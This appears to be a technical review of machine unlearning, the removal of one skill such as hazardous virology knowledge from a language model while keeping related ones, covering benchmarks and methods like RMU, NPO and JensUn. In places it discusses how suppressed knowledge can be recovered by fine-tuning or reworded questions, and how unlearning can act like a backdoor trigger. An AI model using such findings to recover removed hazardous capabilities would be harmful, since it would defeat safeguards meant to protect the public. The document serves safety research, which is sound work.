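# Removing one capability from a language model while keeping closely related ones

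## What it means to remove one skill and keep its neighbours

Selective capability removal means trying to make a language model lose one skill or body of knowledge while keeping closely related ones. A developer might want a model that cannot help with the hazardous parts of virology but can still teach ordinary biology. Researchers also study harmless versions of the problem, such as making a model lose German but keep French. Most of this work is called "machine unlearning". The hard part is limiting what else the model loses, since enough random damage would make it worse at any skill.

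### How a model stores what it learns

A language model is a program that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It computes those probabilities through long chains of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters, and they store whatever the model has learned. Small research models have tens of millions of weights and the largest have trillions. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account by a company that studies the insides of neural networks, gives "Paris is the capital of France" as an example of what weights might encode. The weights don't contain that sentence as text that someone could look up.

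Training sets the weights. The developer starts from random values, runs a batch of text through the model and measures how badly the model predicted it, usually with cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens in the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss is measured in nats, and a higher loss means worse predictions. A loss of 2 nats per token corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about one in seven, for the correct token, and a loss of 3 nats corresponds to about one in twenty. A model that gives equal probability to every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats. If a model's loss on German text is near that figure, it predicts German no better than chance.

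The next step is to compute the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A gradient update then moves every weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Training consists of a great many updates, and an update on a single German sentence can shift weights all over the network, including weights that also serve French and English. *Entanglement* is the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share structure inside a model in this way. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) describes it at the level of parameters, where information about one training example spreads over many parameters and each parameter usually carries information about many examples. That is why Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, warn against thinking of a model as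 a database, where deleting one row leaves the others unchanged.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, with the same update rule. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a variant that uses less computing power and memory. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains two small matrices whose product is added to them, so a weight matrix *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and thin and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA of rank 4 trains only 32,768. Ablating a component means setting its parameters to zero, which removes its contribution to the model and requires no training.

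### The target, its neighbours and the data that stands for them

The *target skill* is the capability or body of knowledge that the developer wants to remove. A *neighbouring skill* is a closely related one that the developer wants to keep. *Collateral damage* is any loss of performance on anything the developer meant to keep.

Dual use is why keeping the neighbouring skills matters so much. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, point out that the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons, and that people use the same understanding of computer security to defend systems and to attack them. A developer who cannot separate the two uses must either accept the risk of misuse or give up the benefits. Roland and colleagues propose serving different versions of a model to different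 users, so that a vetted laboratory gets the virology and the general public does not. This eases the dilemma, but developers still have to remove the dangerous knowledge precisely, because the public version must still be useful to a nurse or a biology student.

It may not be possible to separate one skill cleanly from its neighbours. Bogen and colleagues argue that subjects like synthetic biology or chemistry are too broad and loosely defined to be targets for removal, and that much dangerous knowledge is a combination of harmless pieces. They think removing all of high-school chemistry to prevent one bad combination would probably go too far.

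A model has no built-in control for turning off a skill such as virology, so the developer has to specify the target with examples. The *forget set* is data that represents what the model should lose, and the *retain set* is data that represents what it should keep. The *adjacent set* is the part of what it should keep that is most closely related to the target. For example, in *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and reported the damage to biology-adjacent subjects separately from the damage to general knowledge.

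The forget set is finite, but there is no complete list of what the model should keep. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts what should stay into sixteen tiers by closeness to the target. For the 1986 Challenger disaster, the nearest tier holds questions about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight, and the far tiers cover other accidents and other space missions.

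The choice of retain data has a direct mathematical effect. Most methods that adjust a finished model look for weights that make a sum of this kind small, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) set out in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*:

*J* = λ₁ × (forget term) + λ₂ × (loss on the retain set)

In the simplest version, gradient ascent, the forget term is the negative of the loss on the forget set, so minimising *J* raises that loss. Some methods also add a penalty for moving far from the original weights. No term in *J* directly measures a neighbouring skill that has no text in the retain set. The model keeps such a skill only if the retained text happens to rely on the same weights, or if the forget term happens not to change those weights.

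Some kinds of target have sharper boundaries than others. A single fact looks easiest to delimit because it can be written down, but even a fact has consequences. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France may still state that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. A subject such as biology combines many facts with ways of reasoning about them, and no agreed line separates it from medicine and chemistry. A skill such as a language is hardly a collection of statements, since every Spanish sentence uses Spanish grammar, whatever the sentence is about.

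Anyone can tell Spanish from English, but an article on antibiotics could count as biology or medicine. Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where they knew the correct label of every story. They also removed biology from the Wikipedia model, where they relied on an imperfect classifier for the labels. A good result on languages is therefore weaker evidence about hazardous subjects than it may seem.

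### Three aims that share the name "unlearning"

The oldest aim of unlearning is to match a model that never had the data. It grew out of privacy law, particularly the right to erasure in the European Union's data protection regulation. In Yoon and colleagues' definition, unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable, exactly or within a stated tolerance, from one trained from scratch without the forget set, a precisely specified part of the training data. By this standard, neighbouring skills should be as good as they are in the retrained model, and no better.

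Bogen and colleagues call retraining the "gold standard", with the phrase in quotation marks. Retraining is often prohibitively expensive, and it doesn't guarantee what the model can or can't produce. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw something very like him because its training data included people's own photographs in which he appeared.

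A second aim is to make a capability unavailable, whichever documents the model learned it from. Roland and colleagues want the model to have a low loss on general text and on the specialised subjects it should keep, and a high loss on the subjects it should lack. That loss should stay high even after somebody tries to train the missing subjects back in. The model can meet this aim without resembling any particular retrained model.

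The third aim is only to stop certain outputs. A developer can train a model to refuse, or put a filter between the model and the user, and leave the knowledge in place. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports a similar result from suppressing a single internal feature specific to French in Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The model stopped producing French but understood it as well as before. This might be good enough for a chatbot that should answer only in English, but it is plainly not enough for hazardous knowledge.

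Researchers disagree on how to draw these distinctions. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for matching a retrained model and to use other words, such as suppression or editing, for the rest. Bogen and colleagues mainly distinguish removing training data from suppressing outputs, and they count methods that fine-tune or edit a finished model as suppression. Most work on hazardous knowledge aims to make a capability unavailable, and experiments have to determine whether a given method does that or only stops some outputs.

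### A removal that looks clean

Suppose a developer wants to remove German from a model and keep everything else, including Dutch. The retain set is 99 per cent English and 1 per cent Dutch. The figures below are invented.

| Text | Loss before (nats per token) | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| German (target) | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Dutch (neighbour) | 3.20 | 6.20 |
| English (general text) | 2.50 | 2.52 |
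| Whole retain set | 2.51 | 2.56 |

The removal made the model useless for Dutch, although it looks successful if you read only the first and last rows. German is not far from chance, and the average loss on retained text has risen by 0.05 nats, which means that the typical probability of a correct token fell by about 5 per cent. But loss on Dutch has risen by 3 nats, so the typical probability of the correct Dutch token has dropped by a factor of e³, or about twenty, from one in 25 to roughly one in 490. Because Dutch makes up a hundredth of the retain set, those 3 nats add only 0.03 to the average, and they would add even less if the set contained more English. An adjacent set made up of Dutch alone would have revealed the damage.

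*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It is called a proxy because the questions cover knowledge that borders on or leads up to hazardous knowledge, but leave out the sensitive material itself.

Li and colleagues also tested their own fine-tuning method on Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, where guessing gives 25. Its overall score on MMLU, a test covering dozens of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. Scores in college biology and college computer science stayed about the same. Scores dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the two MMLU subjects closest to the targets, and the researchers acknowledge that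 the method removed introductory knowledge it should have kept.

They trace this to their retain set, Wikitext, a collection of general Wikipedia articles that contained little information about which virology to keep. They had also assembled retain sets specific to biology and cybersecurity, but the method worked better with text quite unlike the forget set, because training on closer text tended to restore the removed knowledge. So the data best suited to protecting a related skill can also undo the removal. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still pairs WMDP's hazardous texts with Wikitext.

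The contrast can be starker with individual facts. Peleg and colleagues targeted the Challenger disaster with six unlearning methods on a small Llama model, using an older training dataset. Five of the six left accuracy on general-knowledge questions within two percentage points of the original 86 per cent, but cut accuracy on the nearest tier, the questions about the shuttle itself, from 44 per cent to between 0 and 16 per cent.

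Researchers have tried four main ways to remove a skill more precisely. One is to fine-tune the finished model with data or objectives that distinguish the target skill more sharply from its neighbours. Another is to edit the model's components, for example after parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into simple parts that the model needs only on some inputs. A third, gradient routing, controls which parameters learn from which data during training, so that the developer can later ablate the parameters reserved for the target skill. The fourth, data filtering, keeps text that teaches the target skill out of the training data.

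Researchers still disagree on two questions about all four. The first is whether overlap limits what can be removed. If a target and its neighbour rest on the same knowledge, perhaps no method can remove one and leave the other intact. On the strict definition that Yoon and colleagues defend, a model must also lose any ability it gained from the forget set. The second is whether removal lasts. A skill that seems to be gone may only be hidden, in which case it would return in a recovery test, usually brief fine-tuning meant to bring it back.

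## How damage to neighbouring skills is measured

Researchers usually check for collateral damage by running a general benchmark such as MMLU before and after the removal. However, the overall score can stay almost the same even when the model gets much worse at a closely related skill, as Li and colleagues' virology results show.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, add that forget questions and retain questions usually come from unrelated sources, so nobody knows how far apart they are. Most of the damage, in their view, lies in the range between, which the usual tests skip. To measure it for biology, they took 584 topics from the WMDP questions, looked up as many as 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each, and had a language model write five multiple-choice questions per article. This gave them about 353,000 different questions. They define the ripple effect at distance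 *x* from the target as

*R*(*x*) = average of (accuracy before − accuracy after) over all topics at distance *x*

The distance comes from a separate model that turns each article into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar subjects. Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. All eight reduced accuracy most on subjects near the target, and for nearly all of them the loss shrank with distance. Earlier reports on the same methods had found only minimal losses on MMLU.

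Some of the loss near the target is presumably intended, and Peleg and colleagues object that *RippleBench* does not distinguish what should be removed from what should be kept. Its automatic distances can also be unreliable. For example, they place the herbicide Agent Orange close to a music album of the same name and to the blood orange.

Another approach is to search for knowledge the model has lost unintentionally. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) generated test questions both close to the removed content and further away. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7 per cent of questions that the original could answer. That figure covers only the weak spots the search found, so the share of all knowledge lost could be far smaller. *PreUnlearn* (2026) proposes auditing pairs of forget and evaluation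 sets before anyone changes the model, to predict which removals will cause such damage.

### SUITE: one disaster and the facts around it

Peleg and colleagues' benchmark, SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events), defines what the model should forget as an explicit list of 25 facts for each of four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. The benchmark tests each fact with direct, reverse and indirect questions. For example, one fact is that the Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The direct question is how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart, and the reverse question is which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. The indirect question is how far into the flight the disaster of January 1986 happened, so the model must first identify the disaster. SUITE's training data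 includes direct and reverse questions but no indirect ones.

Each question has many wordings, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them gets the model to state it. A score of 80 per cent therefore means that at least one wording worked for 80 per cent of the facts, not that the model answers 80 per cent of the questions. For knowledge the model should keep, the score is an ordinary average. Another language model judges the answers in both cases.

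The sixteen tiers cover knowledge the model should keep. When the topic to forget is the Challenger disaster, tier 0 covers the shuttle itself and tier 1 covers the loss of the shuttle Columbia. More distant tiers cover Chernobyl, Apollo 13, the Hindenburg and, in tier 15, the International Space Station. Two further sets of questions check for cruder mistakes. Syntactic questions copy the form of a forget question but change the subject, such as asking how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Lexical questions use a word from the topic in another sense, such as asking for the depth of the Challenger Deep, the deepest known part of the ocean. Other questions test general knowledge, such as the year of Caesar's assassination.

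The order of the tiers is partly subjective, because a language model proposed it and people corrected it. For example, Chernobyl is in tier 3 and the test flights of the shuttle Enterprise are in tier 6, so Chernobyl counts as closer to the Challenger disaster. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) instead measures distance by comparing the model's internal representations of the retain examples with those of the forget set. The closer a retain example was to the forget set, the more the model's answer changed after unlearning. So the link between closeness and damage doesn't depend on how people rank the topics.

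### Passing an earlier test and failing SUITE

To find out how much the choice of test matters, Peleg and colleagues used SUITE's Challenger questions to recreate the design of an earlier benchmark, LKF. This version has only direct forget questions. Its retain questions cover tiers 1 to 5 but leave out the shuttle itself, and its test rewords the retain questions used in training. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on this data with six unlearning methods, then scored each copy on both this test and SUITE's.

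All six unlearned models looked successful on the earlier test. The original model correctly answered 92 per cent of direct questions about the target facts, and the unlearned models answered between 0 and 16 per cent. Their scores on the retain questions were close to or well above the original's.

SUITE gave different results. In the table, JensUn and JensUn++ (Peleg and colleagues' own method) train the model to refuse, and the other methods push it away from its old answers or internal activations. The figures are percentages, and lower is better in the first three columns.

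| Model | Facts known: direct | Facts known: direct or indirect | Facts known: reverse | Shuttle questions (tier 0) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 92 | 100 | 44 | 58.0 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 56.8 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 58.3 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 16 | 56.7 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 | 12 | 57.3 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 57.2 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 58.5 |

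RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, pushes the model's internal activations on forget data towards a random direction. After RMU, direct questions recovered only 4 per cent of the facts, but adding indirect questions raised this to 80 per cent. Reverse questions recovered all the facts. The earlier test contained no such questions, so RMU passed it with nearly all of the knowledge still in the model.

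The damage on the shuttle questions did not show up in MMLU scores, which changed by no more than 1.5 points for any model, even the four that could no longer answer any shuttle question. By MMLU alone, JensUn and JensUn++ would seem to have done no damage. The damage was partly due to the training data, which contained no shuttle questions that the model should keep answering. Most of the methods do better when trained on SUITE's own data.

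The comparison covers only one topic and one model, and tier 0 has 25 test questions, so a difference of 4 percentage points between two methods is a single question. The drop from the original model's 11 correct answers to none is harder to attribute to chance, especially since it happened with four methods.

The NPO results show another weakness of the earlier test. After NPO, the model's accuracy on the retain questions used in training rose from 27.7 to 76.5 per cent, but its accuracy on new questions from the same five tiers fell from 36.0 to 20.8 per cent. The model had learned the answers it trained on while losing others about the same events. A retain score is therefore weak evidence of preserved knowledge if the questions also appeared in training, even in different words.

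The zeros in tier 0 don't all mean the same thing either. When asked for the year of the shuttle's first flight, the model trained with JensUn++ refused, saying it couldn't verify the information, so it may still have the date. Peleg and colleagues asked the RMU model ten lexical questions containing the word "Challenger", once with a capital C and once with a small one. The model produced gibberish for all ten capitalised questions. With a small c it gave plausible answers, though many were wrong. For example, when asked which carmaker produces the "Challenger", it wrote a string of fragments, but it correctly answered Dodge when the word was written "challenger".

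RMU's effect depended on the word "Challenger", which explains both of its failures. Indirect questions that avoid the word still elicit the knowledge, and the model breaks down on questions about the shuttle, the muscle car or the Challenger Deep because they use it. On fresh questions from tiers 1 to 5, which are about other events, RMU's accuracy was 37.6 per cent, against 36.0 per cent for the original model. Its score of zero on the shuttle questions is therefore weak evidence that it lost any knowledge of the shuttle.

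GradDiff, which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, did wider damage. Accuracy fell from 47.6 to 18.8 per cent on tiers 6 to 15, and from 86 to 64 per cent on general knowledge. It also fell from 36 to 6 per cent on the syntactic questions, so the model may have learned to avoid questions of a certain form. The model's MMLU score dropped by only 1.2 points. One likely reason is that MMLU only requires picking a letter, while SUITE requires a written answer, and the model's written answers were often incoherent after GradDiff.

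### Harmless questions in hazardous company

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, start from the fact that real prompts mix subjects. Someone may mention a pathogen and then ask for help with algebra. Their measure, *forget-adjacent utility*, records how well a model handles a harmless question when something from the removed subject stands close by. They define it against ordinary utility:

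ordinary utility = E[*s*(*f*, *x*, *y*)]

adjacent utility = E[*s*(*f*, *T*(*x*; *c*), *y*)]

gap = ordinary utility − adjacent utility

Here *f* is the unlearned model, *x* is a harmless question and *y* is its correct answer. The score *s* is 1 if the model picks the right option and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average. The text *c* comes from the removed subject or alludes to it, and *T* is a way of adding it to the question without changing what is asked or which answer is right. The adjacent average runs over questions, added texts and ways of adding them. A large gap means that the model can answer the questions on their own but stops doing so when text related to the removed subject is added.

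They tested three ways of adding the text:

- **MMLU Perturbed** changes one wrong option. In a question about what a keloid (a kind of scar) is, one of the four options becomes SARS-CoV-2.
- **WMDP→MMLU** puts a WMDP question and its answer in front of an MMLU question, and scores only the answer to the MMLU question.
- **Bio-MNCP** puts a short label in front. The same accounting question appears once under "general biology" and once under "biosecurity risk".

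The first two designs build on older work. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) inserted forget-related words into harmless questions. *SEPS* (2025) put forget and retain questions into the same prompt, and found that most methods with acceptable scores on separate questions fell close to zero on the paper's measure. Putting the retain question first did little to prevent the harm.

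Ling and colleagues ran these tests on Zephyr-7B, the model Li and colleagues had used, after removal with either RMU or RMU-LAT, a variant that adds adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent; random guessing would score 25.

| Model | Ordinary MMLU | One option changed | After a WMDP question | After the label "biosecurity risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
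| RMU | 56.4 | 51.5 | 29.4 | 50.0 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 46.5 | 24.6 | 42.2 |

RMU and RMU-LAT appear to do almost no damage on ordinary MMLU. When a WMDP question comes before the MMLU question, accuracy falls by 27.0 points to 29.4 per cent for RMU, and by 32.9 points to 24.6 per cent for RMU-LAT, which is no better than guessing. Averages over ten training runs are almost the same.

The comparison has to include the original model, because added text can affect any model. Adding a WMDP question lowers the original's score by 2.2 points, so roughly 25 of the 27 points RMU loses come from the unlearning. With the changed option, the original does better than on ordinary MMLU, presumably because a virus is easy to rule out as the definition of a scar. RMU's gap of 4.9 points therefore understates the harm, since it scores 9.6 points below the original on the same questions.

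The label test is the gentlest, and probably the least precise. The single-run scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a set of 64 questions, so RMU's three-point loss is probably two questions. Ling and colleagues add a finer measure, which compares the scores that the unlearned and original models give to the four options and calculates how much more the two models differ under the hazardous label than under the harmless one. Averaged over ten runs, the difference was 1.44 for RMU and 2.54 for RMU-LAT. It was only 0.07 for plain gradient ascent, but that was because the model was broken everywhere and the label made little difference. That model answered 20.8 per cent of the questions correctly under the hazardous label.

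General benchmarks sometimes reveal the damage more clearly. On Qwen3-8B, another open model, RMU cut the ordinary MMLU score from 72.9 to 57.3 per cent. Putting a WMDP question before the MMLU question lowered the score by another 12.8 points, but did not lower the original model's score.

In one example, Ling and colleagues asked the RMU and RMU-LAT models which pigment makes plants green, and both answered chlorophyll. When the researchers added a note that the question came up in a biosecurity review and that nobody was asking for operational instructions, RMU began its answer with "This is a saaaa" and RMU-LAT produced stray words and letters.

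### Lost knowledge and disrupted answers

The RMU model still has its knowledge about chlorophyll, since it answers correctly when the note is absent. It also still has much of the MMLU knowledge that it fails to use after a WMDP question. Ling and colleagues measure *disruption*, in which a prompt keeps the model from using knowledge it still has. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave when a certain word appears. On this account, unlearning teaches the model to treat words from the forget set as triggers, and mostly suppresses the related knowledge without erasing it. The experiment with the capital C fits this account well.

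Losing neighbouring knowledge and writing nonsense in response to trigger words may be equally bad for the user. A biology student can't rely on a model that writes nonsense whenever a pathogen comes up, even if the knowledge is still stored in its weights. But the two faults need different tests. Asking an algebra question after a WMDP question can't show whether the model still knows how vaccines work, because only the algebra is scored. A drop in scores on questions about the neighbouring skill can come from either fault. Li and colleagues' RMU model did much worse on the virology part of MMLU, but virology questions contain many words that could act as triggers. A fairer test would ask about the neighbouring skill in words that don't appear in the forget set. SUITE's indirect questions do this for the facts that should be removed, but many of its shuttle questions name the Challenger.

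SUITE works only for targets that can be written as a list of short answers, which rules out a skill such as German. For languages, it is more natural to measure cross-entropy loss on ordinary text in the target language and its neighbours, which requires no questions.

Loss also shows differences that multiple-choice scores miss. With four options, even a badly damaged model can't score much below 25 per cent. RMU and RMU-LAT both score near that level on WMDP questions, so they look about equally damaged. Ling and colleagues also measured the log-probability of the full correct answer under each model, using 500 of these questions. The average was −11.0 for the original model, −14.7 for RMU and −95.4 for RMU-LAT. The correct answer was therefore about forty times less probable under RMU than under the original model, and its probability under RMU-LAT was close to zero.

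But loss can also fail to show that facts have been lost, because it averages over every token, and most tokens in an article about the space shuttle are ordinary English that any fluent model predicts well. The answers to SUITE's questions are only one to four words long. If a model lost all of these facts, its loss on the article might rise only slightly, just as the MMLU score hardly changed when the score on the shuttle questions fell to zero.

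## Fine-tuning a finished model with a sharper boundary

Most of the collateral damage described so far came from runs where neither the training data nor the objective separated the target from related skills. The retain set for hazardous biology was general Wikipedia text, and the one for the Challenger disaster had no questions about the shuttle itself. Fine-tuning may therefore spare related skills if the developer marks the boundary well. Researchers have tried to do this by adding the most closely related material to the training data, by choosing where the model's internal activations end up, and by removing from each update whatever the target shares with other text.

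### Why the standard methods spill over

Gradient ascent minimises the negative of the loss on the forget set. This is the average of ln *p*, where *p* is again the probability of the correct token, and it has no lower limit. The push on the token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, which grows as *p* shrinks, so training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer.

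The changes reach neighbouring text through shared weights. Let *g*₁ be the gradient of the loss on the forget text and *g*₂ the gradient of the loss on some neighbouring text. One step of gradient ascent raises the neighbour's loss by about

learning rate × (*g*₁ · *g*₂)

The dot product is large if both texts use the same weights in the same way. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, illustrate this with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". A model can become less likely to write "Paris" by losing the fact, the meaning of "capital", or the expectation that an answer follows "is". They estimate that unlearning this sentence also unlearns "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 per cent as strongly. They based the estimate on comparing the weight updates for the two sentences, not on questioning a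 model after training.

GradDiff counters this by adding the loss on a retain set, but the two terms conflict. In Peleg and colleagues' tuning runs on the Challenger disaster, raising the weight on the retain loss from 1 to 5 increased the score on knowledge to keep from 41.4 to 47.4, compared with 51.1 for the original model. But it also brought back 60 per cent of the target facts under at least one wording, up from none.

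NPO (negative preference optimisation) borrows from methods that train models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It has only rejected answers, namely the forget set, and minimises

forget term = (2/β) × average of ln(1 + *r*^β)

where *r* is the probability of the answer under the current model divided by its probability under the original, and β is a constant. The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β). That factor is 1 at the start, when the two models are the same. With β = 1, it drops to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less probable than before. The push therefore fades, and the model is less likely to collapse. However, as Ling and colleagues point out, NPO changes only the size of the push on each example. The direction is still the one gradient ascent would take, so whatever shares weights with the target is still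 in the way.

RMU works on activations. At each layer a model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, and RMU picks one layer and minimises

average of ‖*h* − *cu*‖² on forget text + α × average of ‖*h* − *h*₀‖² on retain text

where *h* is the current activation, *h*₀ is the original model's activation for the same token, *u* is a fixed random direction, *c* is a large number and α sets the balance. Text from the forget set ends up with activations unlike anything the later layers met in training, which is why RMU models often answer in gibberish.

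Ling and colleagues explain the spillover geometrically. They treat the activations of related, harmless text as lying close to a flat patch with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A random direction almost always points away from this patch. If the patch had 100 dimensions in a space of 4,096, about 98 per cent of the squared length of a random direction would, on average, lie outside it. Gradient ascent and NPO usually push activations off the patch too, because the prediction loss they follow does not favour activations near it. The analysis covers a single token and one small step, so it explains this tendency but does not establish what happens over a whole training run.

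### Training data that include the closest neighbours

The simplest way to mark the boundary is with examples on both sides of it. SUITE's training data include some of the syntactic and lexical questions and half of the retain questions from tiers 0 to 10, including questions about the shuttle itself. Peleg and colleagues pair every retain question with a forget question of the same form, so form alone doesn't distinguish the two.

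They trained the same six methods on this data and on data with the earlier design. The table gives results, in per cent, on SUITE's test questions for the Challenger disaster. Here a fact counts as still known if any direct, indirect or reverse question elicits it.

| Method | Facts still known: earlier data | Facts still known: SUITE data | Retain score: earlier data | Retain score: SUITE data |
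|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| NPO | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 | 36 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

GradDiff, which did the most damage with the earlier data, regained more than three quarters of what it had lost with SUITE data and also forgot more of the target. Much of the harm therefore probably came from the earlier examples rather than the method. Some of the improvement may instead come from tuning, because the researchers tuned each method separately and the GradDiff run on SUITE data used a learning rate ten times lower. JensUn is a cleaner comparison, since its retain score rose by 3.4 points even though its learning rate was somewhat higher.

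Better data did not help every method. NPO removed far more of the target but did no less damage to the rest, and RMU still left every fact recoverable with some question. RMU's loss has no term for answers or for the meaning of a question, which may be why a finer list of questions made so little difference.

To find a natural refusal for JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues asked each original model things it could not know, such as what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on a particular day in 1863. For Llama they settled on "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." Both of the method's losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions *P* and *Q* are:

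JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), with *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2

KL(*P* ‖ *M*) is the average of ln(*P*/*M*) over outcomes drawn from *P*. The divergence is zero when *P* and *Q* are the same and cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), so the forget loss cannot grow without limit as it does in gradient ascent.

On forget questions, the loss trains the model to predict each token of the refusal. On retain questions, it penalises any change from the original model's predictions, so it is zero when training starts. GradDiff, NPO and PDU instead train the model on the correct retain answers. In the runs with the earlier data, these three methods did more damage to the knowledge the model should have kept than the methods that try to preserve the original model's behaviour.

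To make forgetting more thorough, JensUn++ gives the model the beginning of the true answer in half of the forget examples and trains it to switch to the refusal partway through. In the other half, the refusal starts at once. Without these partial answers, the model still produced 48 per cent of the Challenger facts under at least one wording, although the training loss had fallen almost to zero. The method also rescales the forget loss at every step by the ratio of the two losses' gradients, so that neither dominates.

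The Challenger results make all the methods look slightly better than they are, because the researchers chose the methods' settings on that topic. In a harder test, they removed all four SUITE topics one after another from three models. The table shows the results before and after JensUn++, in per cent.

| Model | Facts still known | Retain score | Closest neighbours (tier 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 95 → 3 | 53.2 → 51.6 | 44.0 → 38.7 |
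| Ministral 3, 3 billion parameters | 88 → 3 | 53.1 → 50.1 | 38.7 → 29.3 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 89 → 3 | 52.0 → 51.0 | 40.0 → 37.3 |

Three of the topics have a tier 0, with 75 test questions in total, so the losses there are four, seven and two questions. GradDiff's score on the same questions fell to 17.3 per cent on Llama. This is the best published evidence that removal after training can spare close neighbours, at least when the target is a short list of facts.

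JensUn++ does not beat the older JensUn on every measure. On Qwen, JensUn left slightly fewer of the facts (2 per cent) and had a slightly higher retain score (52.5), but 92 per cent of its answers to forget questions were gibberish. The boundary is also still inexact. When asked what material covered the nose cap of the Challenger orbiter, the Llama model trained with JensUn++ refused to answer, while the original model had answered incorrectly.

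### Choosing where the activations go

Ling and colleagues try to mark the boundary in the objective instead of the data. Their method, RA² (retain-anchored attraction), keeps the idea of moving activations on forget text but replaces RMU's random destination with a familiar one. It works as follows on Zephyr-7B:

- The method collects the activations that ordinary Wikipedia text produces at layer 7 and picks 5,000 that are spread widely apart. These are the anchors, and the method keeps adjusting them to the retain text during training.
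- For each token of forget text, it finds the three anchors whose directions are closest to the token's own activation.
- It trains the model to turn the activation towards those three anchors.
- At layer 8, it penalises any change in the activations on retain text, so that the rest of the model still receives what it is used to.

The loss for turning one activation *h* is

Σ α_*j* × (1 − cos(*h*, *r*_*j*))

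where *r*_*j* is an anchor, cos is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, and the weights α_*j* add up to 1 and are larger for closer anchors. After training, a sentence about a pathogen produces activations that resemble those of some ordinary sentence. The model can no longer compute the hazardous answer from them, but the later layers can still work with them.

The benefit is clearest on the mixed-question test, which puts a WMDP question before each MMLU question. RA² scored 43.0 per cent (42.2 averaged over ten runs), compared with 29.4 for RMU and 55.9 for the original model, so it avoided about half of the drop RMU caused. The two methods scored almost the same on ordinary MMLU and on WMDP's biology questions, where RA² scored 29.8 per cent and RMU 28.6.

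Ling and colleagues tested whether the destination was responsible by rotating the target direction away from the anchors while keeping the rest of the method fixed. The figures are percentages.

| Angle from the anchors | WMDP (lower is better) | Ordinary MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 30.6 | 56.8 | 44.6 |
| 30° | 29.1 | 57.1 | 33.8 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 57.1 | 28.3 |
| 90° | 28.5 | 57.3 | 24.0 |
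| 180° | 29.3 | 57.2 | 25.9 |

Forgetting and the ordinary MMLU score hardly changed, but the mixed-question score fell to chance. This is good evidence that where activations land affects how well the model answers harmless questions near the target.

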